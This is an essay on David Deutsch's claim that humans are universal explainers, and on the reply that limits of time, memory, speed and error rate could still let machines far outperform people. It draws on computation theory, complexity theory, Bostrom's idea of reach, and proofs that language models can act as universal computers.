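# In-principle universality and resource-bounded competence in human and machine minds

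## What the universality argument claims and what the reply disputes

In debates about human and machine intelligence, universality is the thesis that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. The British physicist David Deutsch gave its best-known defence in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He concluded from it that no machine could ever surpass people in the way that people surpass apes. The main reply is that people have finite lives and small memories and make frequent mistakes, so a machine less limited in these ways could understand far more in practice, whether or not the thesis is true.

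The standard example is quantum mechanics. An ape cannot learn it, and nobody expects more time or better teaching to help. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, asks what humans can hope to understand, and elsewhere he has speculated that some aspects of reality lie beyond human brains just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. A contributor to the website Edge raises the same worry and adds that the human forebrain is only a few ounces bigger than the chimpanzee's. The dispute is whether a machine could similarly grasp a theory that no human can. Deutsch says no, though much depends on what "can" means.

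### Universal machines

A computer is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can do the work of any other computer, given the right program and enough time and memory. In 1936, Alan Turing imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such device could imitate any other, step by step, if its tape held a description of the other device.

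Nobody can build an endless tape, so real computers only approximate Turing's machine. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a December 2023 conversation, Deutsch told the interviewer Joseph Walker that the computer in front of him was a very good approximation. It had a finite memory and would one day break down, but a video call came nowhere near those limits, so for that purpose it behaved exactly as Turing's machine would. He added that a universal machine starts with almost no knowledge. It can be programmed to speak any language, but someone has to create the program first.

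### The argument in two halves

Deutsch set out the case most compactly in *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines capable of every kind of thinking that people do, would not be fundamentally more intelligent than humans. Deutsch split his answer into hardware and software.

His hardware argument starts from the premise that human brains are Turing-complete. If so, only a lack of speed or memory can stop a brain from running a program, and people can add to both. If somebody built a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people could use it, or its technology, to think equally fast. Adding outside memory or computing power to a human mind in this way is called augmentation, and how far it can remove the limits is a question for computation theory.

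The software half of the argument addresses the objection that some concepts may be closed to people however much hardware they add, because other beings have brains specially adapted to those concepts. Deutsch supposes that one part of the brain is responsible for love, or for mathematical insight, and that a person is born without it. That part connects to the rest of the brain as every other part does, through electrical signals and chemicals whose concentrations vary. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, and the person fitted with it could then feel love. Deutsch concludes that the special hardware is itself a computer, so the first half of the argument already covers it.

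In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers Rees with a different argument, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces. If the "capacity" that humans lack is speed and memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no automation could supply it, then Rees is saying that humans cannot explain part of the world. Deutsch regards this as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural, such as going back to the myth of Persephone.

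He concludes from the two halves that humans and AGIs have the same range, meaning everything a mind could understand with unlimited time and memory. He calls a mind with the widest possible range a universal explainer, because it can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. On this view, people are already universal explainers, so a machine can match their range but not exceed it.

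The argument's claim about computation is more secure than its claim about explanations. Turing's result is a theorem, and most scientists would grant that a brain is a physical system whose workings a computer could reproduce. But even if a brain can run any program, it does not follow that a person can come to understand any explanation. A suitable program could exist that a human mind, starting from where it is, would never find or be able to take on. One participant in the online discussion remarks that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another objects that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. That seems correct as a reading of the book, but the less understanding resembles computing, the less Turing's theorem supports the claim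 about explanations.

In chapter 7 of the book, Deutsch says his guess is that every true AI would be a person and a general-purpose explainer, and that he only tentatively assumes there are no intermediate levels. He told Patel that a related claim, that all interesting problems are soluble, is a philosophical theory which no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that every specific proposal of an insoluble problem has so far been a bad explanation.

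### What Deutsch himself excepts

None of this was ever meant to deny that time and memory run out. Early in the interview with Patel, Deutsch stops to qualify the word "any". He and Patel could have any conversation, one might say; but in a hundred years both will presumably be dead, so the number of conversations open to them is strictly limited. Some problems also depend on sheer speed. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, and Deutsch notes that there are many instances which people could not solve in the age of the universe. The arithmetic is easy to check for the crudest method, which is to try every tour. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ of them, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need roughly ten thousand times the present age of the universe. (Cleverer methods do far better on most maps of that size.)

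Patel later asked whether a computer could simulate the whole universe. Deutsch said it could not, because it would lack the memory and time, and added that one can understand universality only by separating such shortages from a lack of computational capacity. The definition of universality therefore sets aside limits on speed and memory.

The book makes the same allowance. Deutsch denies that there can be "such a thing as a superhuman mind as such", but he says that further automation is possible and would let the existing kind of human thinking go faster and with more working memory, while machines that do not think take over the drudgery. He concludes that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

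The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) discusses that last phrase in the comments under the post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. In an earlier book he had quoted the paragraph without its middle and objected that Deutsch had lost touch with the real world. He argued that even if human understanding has universal reach, people have plenty of shortcomings here and now, and robots able to exterminate them would be unequal to them in at least one important sense. When a reader defended Deutsch, Häggström added that by the same reasoning he could not lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess, since he too is a universal explainer.

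The reader protested that Deutsch never argued that universality protects anyone from extermination, and supplied the missing sentences about speed and memory. The reader is right about what the book says, but the chess example still holds. Häggström and Carlsen have the same range in Deutsch's sense, and Häggström could in principle come to understand any of Carlsen's moves, but Häggström will still lose. The result of the game doesn't depend on whether the difference between them is called "important", which is partly a matter of wording.

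Deutsch does not appear to have given up any of this in his public statements of 2025 and 2026, though interviewers now ask him about existing systems. In September 2025 he responded to a test for general intelligence proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is chiefly a matter of choosing one's motivations, which is different from turning prompts into output. The same month, according to the summary in Sana's *David Deutsch*, he discussed with the founder of a software company why tools enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. A podcast host who interviewed him in February 2026 found his views on AI risk puzzling and described him, in the Audible listing, as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. The topics included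 whether faster AIs could outcompete people and whether augmented humans would keep up, which is nearly the same question as the present dispute. In July 2026 he led a session on the limitations of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in TCS's series *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*. Deutsch has for years held two compatible views, that language models are not general intelligences and that a real AGI would have the same range as a person.

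### The reply as an argument

Critics of Deutsch have made the reply in many ways, often by complaining that he is unworldly, but its logic can be stated simply.

1. Two minds have the same range if they could understand the same things given unlimited time and memory.
2. What a mind actually understands by a given date depends on the time, memory, accuracy and learning speed it has really had.
3. Minds with the same range can differ in those resources, and nothing in the definition of range caps the difference.
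4. Therefore two minds can have the same range and still differ enormously in what they understand and do.

The difference in what two minds achieve under real limits is the practical gap between them, and the conclusion is that equal range does not imply a small one. What each mind does reliably within its limits is its resource-bounded competence. (The linguist Noam Chomsky uses "competence" for nearly the opposite, a speaker's knowledge of a language with lapses of memory and attention set aside.)

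In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch said that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. The psychologist Steven Pinker answered that one would be ill-advised to play video games on it, and Deutsch agreed that modern games need specialised graphics chips. With some extra memory, the washing machine's chip could run the same programs as a gaming computer, but it might produce frames far too slowly for anyone to play. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique from June 2025, makes the general point that nobody infers from the Turing-completeness of two computers that they are equally capable.

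The argument is logically hard to fault, but it is also quite modest. The claim that machines will in fact far outperform people requires evidence about how much the resources matter. The four lines above contain no such evidence, and they are compatible with a practical gap too small to notice.

Some of Deutsch's allies think the gap would be manageable. One of them, quoted by a reader under Häggström's post, estimates that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on something. A thousand people who never tire would be a formidable team, but the comparison holds only if people who each hold a piece of a problem can do what one mind holding all of it could do. For some problems, that may be false.

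A better argument for a small gap comes from Pinker, and Deutsch endorses it. Much knowledge comes from experiments, and thinking faster does not shorten an experiment such as a clinical trial. This limits the advantage of faster thinking wherever knowledge depends on experiments. The limit is much weaker in mathematics or chess, where the thinker has everything needed from the start. Even the sociologist Harry Collins, a firm sceptic of machine science, accepts in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that in such closed domains computers can make discoveries that humans cannot, because humans lack the endurance, speed or calculating power.

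Deutsch would resist the third line of the argument. He accepts the definition of range, which is his own, and he concedes in his remark about the hundred-year life that outcomes depend on resources. But he would argue that if people can always equip themselves with whatever hardware the machines have, then differences in resources are temporary, and the practical gap closes as fast as people choose to close it. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that radical augmentation would produce a different kind of intelligence rather than show what human intelligence can do. Patel raised a simpler doubt, about whether anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily.

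For Deutsch, the gap between what apes and humans can understand and do (the ape–human gap) is a difference between creatures that do not create explanations and creatures that can create any explanation, though he attributes it more to the ape's mental program than to its brain. Two universal explainers cannot differ in this way, and those who make the reply need not say that they can. They claim only that two minds of equal range might differ in what they get done by as much as apes and humans do.

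### Direct and indirect reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws much the same contrast in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), using the terms "direct reach" and "indirect reach". He first describes three forms that a greater-than-human intellect might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together; a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He then defines a mind's direct reach as what it can do with the faculties it has, while its indirect reach includes whatever it could do by first building something more capable.

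Bostrom argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could in time develop the technology to create the others. He says present-day humanity has this indirect reach too, if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. But he notes that the three are closer to one another than any of them is to us, because each could create the others sooner than we could create the first. He finds no definite ranking of the three by direct reach, though he suggests that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two.

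Deutsch's equal range resembles Bostrom's equal indirect reach, but the two men draw opposite conclusions from it. Deutsch treats the equality as the main point, while Bostrom mentions it in the course of explaining why a superintelligence would be so powerful. The concepts also differ in whether people must understand what is discovered. If people build a machine and the machine settles a question, the answer falls within their indirect reach even if nobody ever follows the reasoning. Range, in Deutsch's sense, requires that they understand it. A world in which machines make the discoveries and people live off the results would therefore confirm Bostrom's equality without supporting Deutsch's.

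### The stronger claim that some truths are closed to humans

People often confuse the reply with a bolder thesis, that there are truths no human could grasp with any amount of time and help. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea its standard form in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Rees's speculation about the chimpanzee is of the same type.

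The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied in "Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure" (2017) that representing something accurately is different from finding it intuitive. Nobody can picture what quantum mechanics describes, for example, but physicists can represent it accurately in equations. In a later paper with the physicist Taner Edis, "The End of Science?" (2020), they add that writing, mathematics, instruments and other people all extend what a bare brain can represent, and that these aids can be combined with no obvious limit. Even if an unaided brain cannot represent a subject, that therefore does little to show that people with these aids cannot.

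This is a good answer to McGinn, and it brings Boudry and Vlerick close to Deutsch. It does not answer the reply, because McGinn's thesis is about which theories humans could ever understand, while the reply is about what people can understand with the resources they have. A theory can be open to humans in Boudry and Vlerick's sense and still take four hundred years of study. Someone who dies after sixty of those years is, in practice, no better off than if the theory were closed to humans.

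A critic of Deutsch can therefore grant universality in full, including the uncertain step from computing to explaining, without weakening their case. The critic has to show that the limits on actual people are tight enough to matter. Four limits come up repeatedly. People have only some decades in which to work. Their working memory lets them hold and manipulate only a little information at once. They make errors, which add up over a long chain of reasoning. And they learn slowly, so they spend much of their careers catching up with what others have already done. Deutsch's exception for speed and memory clearly covers lifespan and working memory. Whether it covers error is less clear, because a thinker can improve accuracy by spending time rechecking the work, and how much accuracy that time adds depends on how often the checking also goes wrong.

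## What computation theory says about speed, memory and cost

A universal machine can reproduce the result of any other machine's computation, but Turing's theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. Suppose a person runs a program by hand at one step a second, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years. They would complete about 5 × 10⁸ steps. An ordinary processor carries out a few billion simple instructions a second, so it would complete the same number in well under a second. At the same pace, the person would need about 285 years to match one second of work by a processor that does three billion steps a second, and about 25 million years to match one day of it. These figures understate the gap, because one machine instruction can multiply two 19-digit numbers, which takes a person much longer than a second on paper.

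A universal machine can have simple rules. In 2009 the computer scientists Turlough Neary and Damien Woods described one with 15 internal states and two symbols, whose table of rules has only 30 entries. Anyone who can follow the table, and who has enough paper and time, can in principle run any program ever written, including programs they cannot explain. Universality therefore requires little, and very different things can have it.

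### Fixed memory and outside storage

The paper is essential because a machine with a fixed memory, which computer scientists call a finite automaton, is not strictly universal. If it has k bits of memory in total, it can be in only 2ᵏ different states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it must repeat what it did from there, so it either stops within 2ᵏ steps or loops forever. It therefore cannot do some simple tasks, such as checking that a string of opening brackets of any length is followed by the same number of closing brackets.

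A brain without aids is presumably a finite automaton too. A pencil and unlimited paper remove that restriction, because Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk doing sums on paper. The premise of Deutsch's hardware argument, that human brains are Turing-complete, is therefore strictly true only of a brain with outside storage. Deutsch can accept this, because every computer ever built also needs unlimited storage to be Turing-complete. But it means that his argument relies on human augmentation from the start.

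In practice, how much information a mind can hold at once and how quickly it can fetch the rest usually limit it far more than its number of possible states. A memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and no machine will ever work through them all.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have wrongly treated these requirements as a detail for engineers. He points out that nearly every problem people want to solve is computable in Turing's sense, so the important question is which of them anyone can solve with the resources available.

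Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of digits in a number or of cities on a map. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ or a similar expression with n in the exponent. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so multiplying two thousand-digit numbers takes about a million. Factoring an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is far too many to carry out for a thousand digits. Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the division is rough, since a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but such methods are rare.

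Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked about an easier problem, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always do this in principle by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities, but for n = 1,000 the search would take far longer than the universe has existed. Whether a much faster method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open. It asks whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists assume that it cannot.

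Growth rates like these determine what extra speed is worth. Suppose that one mind works a thousand or a million times as fast as another, and that both use the same method:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Gain in solvable size from a thousandfold speed advantage | Gain from a millionfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | about 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
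| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | n grows by about 10 | n grows by about 20 |

When a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra unit of size doubles the work. Ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so the thousandfold advantage adds only about ten units to the size that can be solved. In 50 years, the person with the pencil could finish a problem of this kind up to size 28. The processor, running day and night for the same 50 years, would do about nine billion times as many steps but reach only size 62. On a problem that takes n² steps, the person could reach a size of about 23,000 and the processor about two billion.

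Complexity theory therefore supports both sides of the dispute. When the number of steps grows exponentially with problem size n, a vastly faster mind can solve only slightly larger problems than a slow one in the same time. If the number of steps grows as a low power of n, the faster mind can solve much larger problems. In either case, a better method can help more than any increase in speed.

Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one in each. A person sees why at once. But when Aaronson wrote, a standard solver given the same statement as a logical formula, for 1,000 holes, would try placing one pigeon after another for an exponential number of steps. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid taking exponentially many steps on this problem. The person is faster because one reason covers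 all the cases, which is close to what Deutsch means by an explanation. A machine that used such a reason would have the same advantage, and nothing in complexity theory implies that only people can find one.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applied the same mathematics to minds in "The Tractable Cognition Thesis" (2008). She argues that a theory of the mind should include only computations that people could finish with realistic resources. One version of this idea restricts minds to computations that run in polynomial time. Van Rooij considers that too strict. She allows the time to grow exponentially with one feature of a problem, k, as long as it grows only polynomially with the problem's overall size, n. People can manage a task that takes 2ᵏ × n steps, for example, while k stays small. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it takes about a million steps, whereas 2ⁿ would be a number with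 302 digits.

If she is right, people carry out only a tiny part of the computations they could with unlimited time. The thesis applies to machines too, but constrains them less. Going from k = 10 to k = 30 multiplies the work by about a million, and a processor is faster than a person with a pencil by much more than that. If k is the number of interacting factors in a problem, the same increase in k could be the difference between a problem a person can think through and one they cannot.

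### Whether hard problems cap a machine's advantage

Some writers have concluded from complexity theory that no machine could get far ahead of people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument from posts by the technologist Ramez Naam. According to this argument, the resources needed to solve most interesting problems rise steeply with the size of the problem, so even a much better mind could solve only slightly larger versions of them. The rewards would also be only slightly larger, so the long-run consequences would be small. Gwern thinks almost every step of this is questionable or false.

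In most of these theorems, a problem is hard if no fast method solves every instance of it exactly. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* infers that such results put no practical bound on what AI or humans can do. Hardly anyone needs an exact answer to every instance. Trying every tour of a travelling-salesman map would take far too long with 30 cities, but Gwern notes that programs have found the shortest tour of a map with 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. Planning software has solved logical formulas with more than 100 million clauses, although solving such formulas in general is among the hardest problems in NP. Naam's own example of an intractable problem was protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins without solving the problem in general.

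Gwern also argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game, and Gwern calculates that it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This calculation treats every game as a win or a loss, so the real figure would depend on how many games were drawn. Small advantages build up in the same way wherever rivals compete repeatedly, as in investment or shipping.

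These examples are strong evidence that worst-case hardness rarely prevents a useful advantage, but there are exceptions. A commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who claims to study complexity theory, accepts the usual caveats but replies that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Chaotic systems are the obvious example, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, whoever made it. A reader in a LessWrong discussion with nearly the same title as Gwern's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI* adds that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers. Judging by complexity, one would correctly expect sorting a list to be easy and simulating quantum mechanics to be hard.

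Gwern's claim therefore seems right for problems with some structure that an approximation can exploit, including logistics, planning and board games. It is doubtful for breaking well-designed codes, where someone has picked the instances to be hard, and wrong for long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. Complexity theory neither limits the practical gap in general nor shows that it is large. People wrote and ran the programs that solved the travelling-salesman maps, so the record tours are achievements of humans using computers, and Deutsch can fairly count them as support for his view.

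### Language models as universal computers

Proofs about language models show that a machine can be universal without being capable. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Nearly all language models use a neural-network design called the transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers.

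*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses what a slightly idealised transformer can compute. Under standard assumptions, a transformer that must answer immediately cannot solve even some simple step-by-step problems, such as whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. It can compute more if it first writes intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and how much more depends on the length of the chain. A chain proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A chain proportional to the input's length lets the transformer simulate any finite automaton, and a chain of polynomial length lets it solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. The proof uses one token for each step of a Turing machine, so the length of the chain is a resource in the same sense as time or memory.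 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, adds that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be any length.

An actual model reads only a limited stretch of text at once, which makes it a finite automaton. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, overcame this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. Simple code fetched an instruction from the memory, passed it to the model and stored the values the model returned, so the model acted as the processor. With suitable prompts and no further training, this arrangement could run Neary and Woods's 15-state machine exactly.

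Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, then removed the need for separate memory. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro read from the front of a long string and add its output to the end, so that the string itself served as storage. A machine of this kind is a Lag system, a type of computer that the logician Hao Wang had shown to be universal in 1963. Their system had 2,027 rules, and they found a single prompt with which Gemini applied every one correctly. Because the list is finite, checking each rule was enough to prove that the model could run any program if the string could grow without limit. Programs would run very slowly, since the whole string has to pass through the model again and again.

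In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (January 2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans reduced the list to 1,857 rules and repeated the proof with a Llama 4 model. They then tested untrained networks with random internal settings. They trained only a codebook, which translated the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size that varied with the design, these networks also applied all 1,857 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but adds nothing to what it can compute.

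*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that a single fixed transformer of finite precision, using only a chain of thought, is not universal if it must handle inputs of every length. Such a transformer cannot even do arithmetic on arbitrarily long expressions. Rounding makes the signals that mark token positions repeat, and the influence of any one token fades as the text grows. In a transformer with L layers that reads n tokens, changing one earlier token alters the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the paper also proves that an agent built from such transformers, with a memory module and some simple tools, is universal.

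The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what can grow with the task. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), for example, keeps the transformer's size fixed but gives it a longer context window (the text it can read at once) for tasks that need more memory. Each positive result assumes that some form of memory can grow without limit, just as the clerk needs an unlimited supply of paper.

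With such a store, an untrained network and the best model in the world are equally universal. But when given a question in English, the untrained network produces gibberish, while the best model may write working software. Since two universal machines can differ this much, computational universality cannot show that the practical gap between two minds is small.

Deutsch's own view of apes has the same implication. He told Patel he would guess that a fully human mind could be installed in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, though doing so would be highly immoral. An ape has much less memory, he said, but people don't use all of theirs. If he is right, the gap between apes and humans is a gap between two universal computers. Deutsch attributes that gap to the program instead of the hardware. This is coherent, but it means his case depends very little on Turing's theorem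 and much more on the less secure claim about explanations.

### Running a procedure and understanding it

The person with the pencil probably doesn't understand the programs they run. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, someone who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics have replied that the whole system of person, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if the person does not. The thesis is about what people can understand, and the person in the room still knows no Chinese, so it doesn't matter here whether the system understands.

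Aaronson imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation history up to some generous length. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that could hold such a conversation exists in the mathematical sense. Some of Searle's critics think the table's size is the important thing, because a program compact and fast enough to reply in time would have to contain concepts and ways of reasoning that a table doesn't need. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but takes no position on it.

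He is more definite about knowledge. Knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method for answering a very large family of questions, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". This condition explains some everyday oddities. Many people could confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. By this standard, the clerk who simulates a program does not know what the program knows, because each follow-up question would take the clerk decades or centuries more to answer.

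Gwern applies the point to arguments from Turing-completeness, using the example of an ant that could perhaps understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. Gwern objects that no such ant will ever exist, that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and that somebody would first have had to set the ant up to use them well.

A better argument for Deutsch's view than hand simulation is that explaining something usually takes far fewer steps than computing it. We can understand why a kettle boils without tracking every molecule. In an extreme case that Deutsch gave Patel, the laws of physics contain a function that no computer can evaluate. Physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but still understand the physical world. On this view, a person can understand what a processor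 does without matching its speed, just as no one needs to place a thousand pigeons to see that they will not fit in fewer holes, one to a hole.

Nothing guarantees that an explanation will be short. In the case of mathematical proofs, Church and Turing showed that no computer can decide whether any given statement is provable. If a computable formula gave a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement of a given size, a computer could decide this by trying every proof up to that length. So there is no such formula, and some short statements have only enormously long proofs. New axioms may shorten a particular proof, and Deutsch could reply that most of these statements interest nobody. But it is an open question whether all the interesting truths have explanations that a person could absorb in a lifetime, and computation theory offers no reason to assume that they do.

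### What augmentation equalises

A defender of Deutsch can argue that people do not have to run programs by hand, because they have computers. They can buy storage and processing, and a trillion steps costs next to nothing. On this view, the person only has to find and grasp the explanation, which is usually short. If even that takes more speed or memory than a brain has, people can add hardware to the brain. The LessWrong commenter alanf goes further, arguing that AGIs will exist only if people learn how to write them, and that people who know how to write an AGI can also simulate one. alanf concludes that memory and processor speed cannot limit human understanding, and asks what other factor could.

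This is convincing about storage and raw calculation, which tools equalise, but less convincing about understanding. Engineers train neural networks without knowing in detail how the finished networks work, so somebody could build an AGI and still not understand its ideas. Simulating the AGI would give them its answers, but, much like the person in Searle's Chinese room, they would not understand those answers.

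The time people spend thinking also limits how much faster tools can make their work. Suppose a person spends a tenth of their time on a problem reading results, understanding them and deciding what to try next, and the rest calculating. Tools that calculate a thousand times as fast would make the whole job just under ten times as fast, because the reading and deciding would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s), which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). A machine that also did the reading and deciding a thousand times as fast would finish in about a hundredth of the time a person would need with the same tools.

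The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), describes a task that people could not do because there were too many things to control. People can fly helicopters, but they never managed to fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital flight controllers handled most of the control. The pilot now directs where the drone goes but still cannot balance four rotors. Tools for thinking may often help in this way, by extending what people achieve without much changing what they understand.

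Wolfram believes in universality at least as strongly as Deutsch does. He holds that almost any system above a low threshold can perform computations as sophisticated as any other's. In his essay, he writes that there would not be much to discuss if the question were about computation in general, but brains have the more specialised task of reducing a large amount of sensory data to a few decisions. They rely on shortcuts because, for many processes, the only general way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. He thinks limited working memory is one reason people cannot generally run code in their heads. They can have a computer run it, but their brains will pick out only certain features of the output.

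He suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of these shortcuts in mind at once. It might use far more concepts than the 30,000 or so common words of a human language, build more layers of abstraction, and notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn. People listening to such a mind might understand only fragments, like a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

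Wolfram is speculating from comparisons with animals and neural networks and from his experience of designing a programming language. He has no measurements of how understanding grows with brain size. Parts of his essay also favour Deutsch. Wolfram says that most higher abstractions do not seem different in kind once he understands them, and that some ideas that looked obscure when he began his language can now be understood with education alone. He expects that a bigger brain could give people at least a rough, simplified account of its thoughts. He suspects that reaching higher abstractions depends partly on education and partly on brain capacity. If education turns out to matter much more, Deutsch will have been largely right.

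Deutsch could accept that this bottleneck exists and propose removing it by speeding up the reading and deciding as well as the calculation. Computation theory doesn't forbid this, but it would mean replacing or bypassing most of what a brain does, which is a much bigger undertaking than buying a computer. Nobody yet knows how to do it, whereas a machine would have the fast hardware from the start.

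Suppose added processors came to do all but a thousandth of a person's thinking. It is hard to say exactly at what point that person would stop being an example of human ability. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be legitimate if a computer is not, and what the "unaided" human intellect can do. He mentions work by the computer scientist Andrew Drucker. Drucker used a collection of stock photographs to increase the memory available for mental arithmetic, and nobody would say that his calculations had stopped being human.

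The extreme case is clear even though there is no sharp line. Someone who does nearly all their thinking on added processors might be the same person as before, with the same memories and aims, and if they understood a theory, a person would have understood it. That would support Deutsch's claim about range and give people a way to keep up with machines. But their results would be evidence mainly about the processors, and would reveal little about what an ordinary person can understand.

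## How error rates limit long chains of reasoning

Extra processors make a mind faster, but if its error rate per step stays the same, it still completes the same number of steps on average before its first mistake, just in less time. Accuracy therefore limits what a mind can do, independently of its speed.

Suppose a piece of reasoning has n steps, each step independently goes wrong with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. Each step is right with probability 1 − p, so the whole chain is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

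| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically none | about 7 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the chance of success depends only on n × p, the expected number of errors. Dividing the error rate by ten allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a test of 100 single steps, a mind that is right on 99% of steps would usually score within a mark or two of one that is right on 99.9%. On a chain of 1,000 steps, the first would almost always fail, while the second would succeed more than a third of the time.

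Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for chain length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(1 − p) steps, and this number rises very steeply as the error rate per step, p, approaches zero. They conclude that improvements that look small on short tests can produce large gains on long tasks. For a chain of 1,000 steps to succeed 99% of the time, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000.

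This formula is a baseline for a mind that never checks its work. Real reasoning violates all of the formula's assumptions to some degree. Some steps are much harder than others, some mistakes don't matter, and people often notice a mistake and go back.

### Error correction and its price

Deutsch would answer that minds do check their work. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that error correction is essential to any computation of unlimited length, and that this is why universal computers are digital.

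The arithmetic supports his argument. If the person with a 1% error rate had to restart a 1,000-step chain after each failure, they would need about 23,000 attempts on average to complete it, and some way to recognise the successful one. If they instead checked each step before going on, and caught and fixed 90% of errors, their error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. They could then complete a chain ten times as long with about the same chance of success. If checking a step takes as long as doing it, this doubles the work per step.

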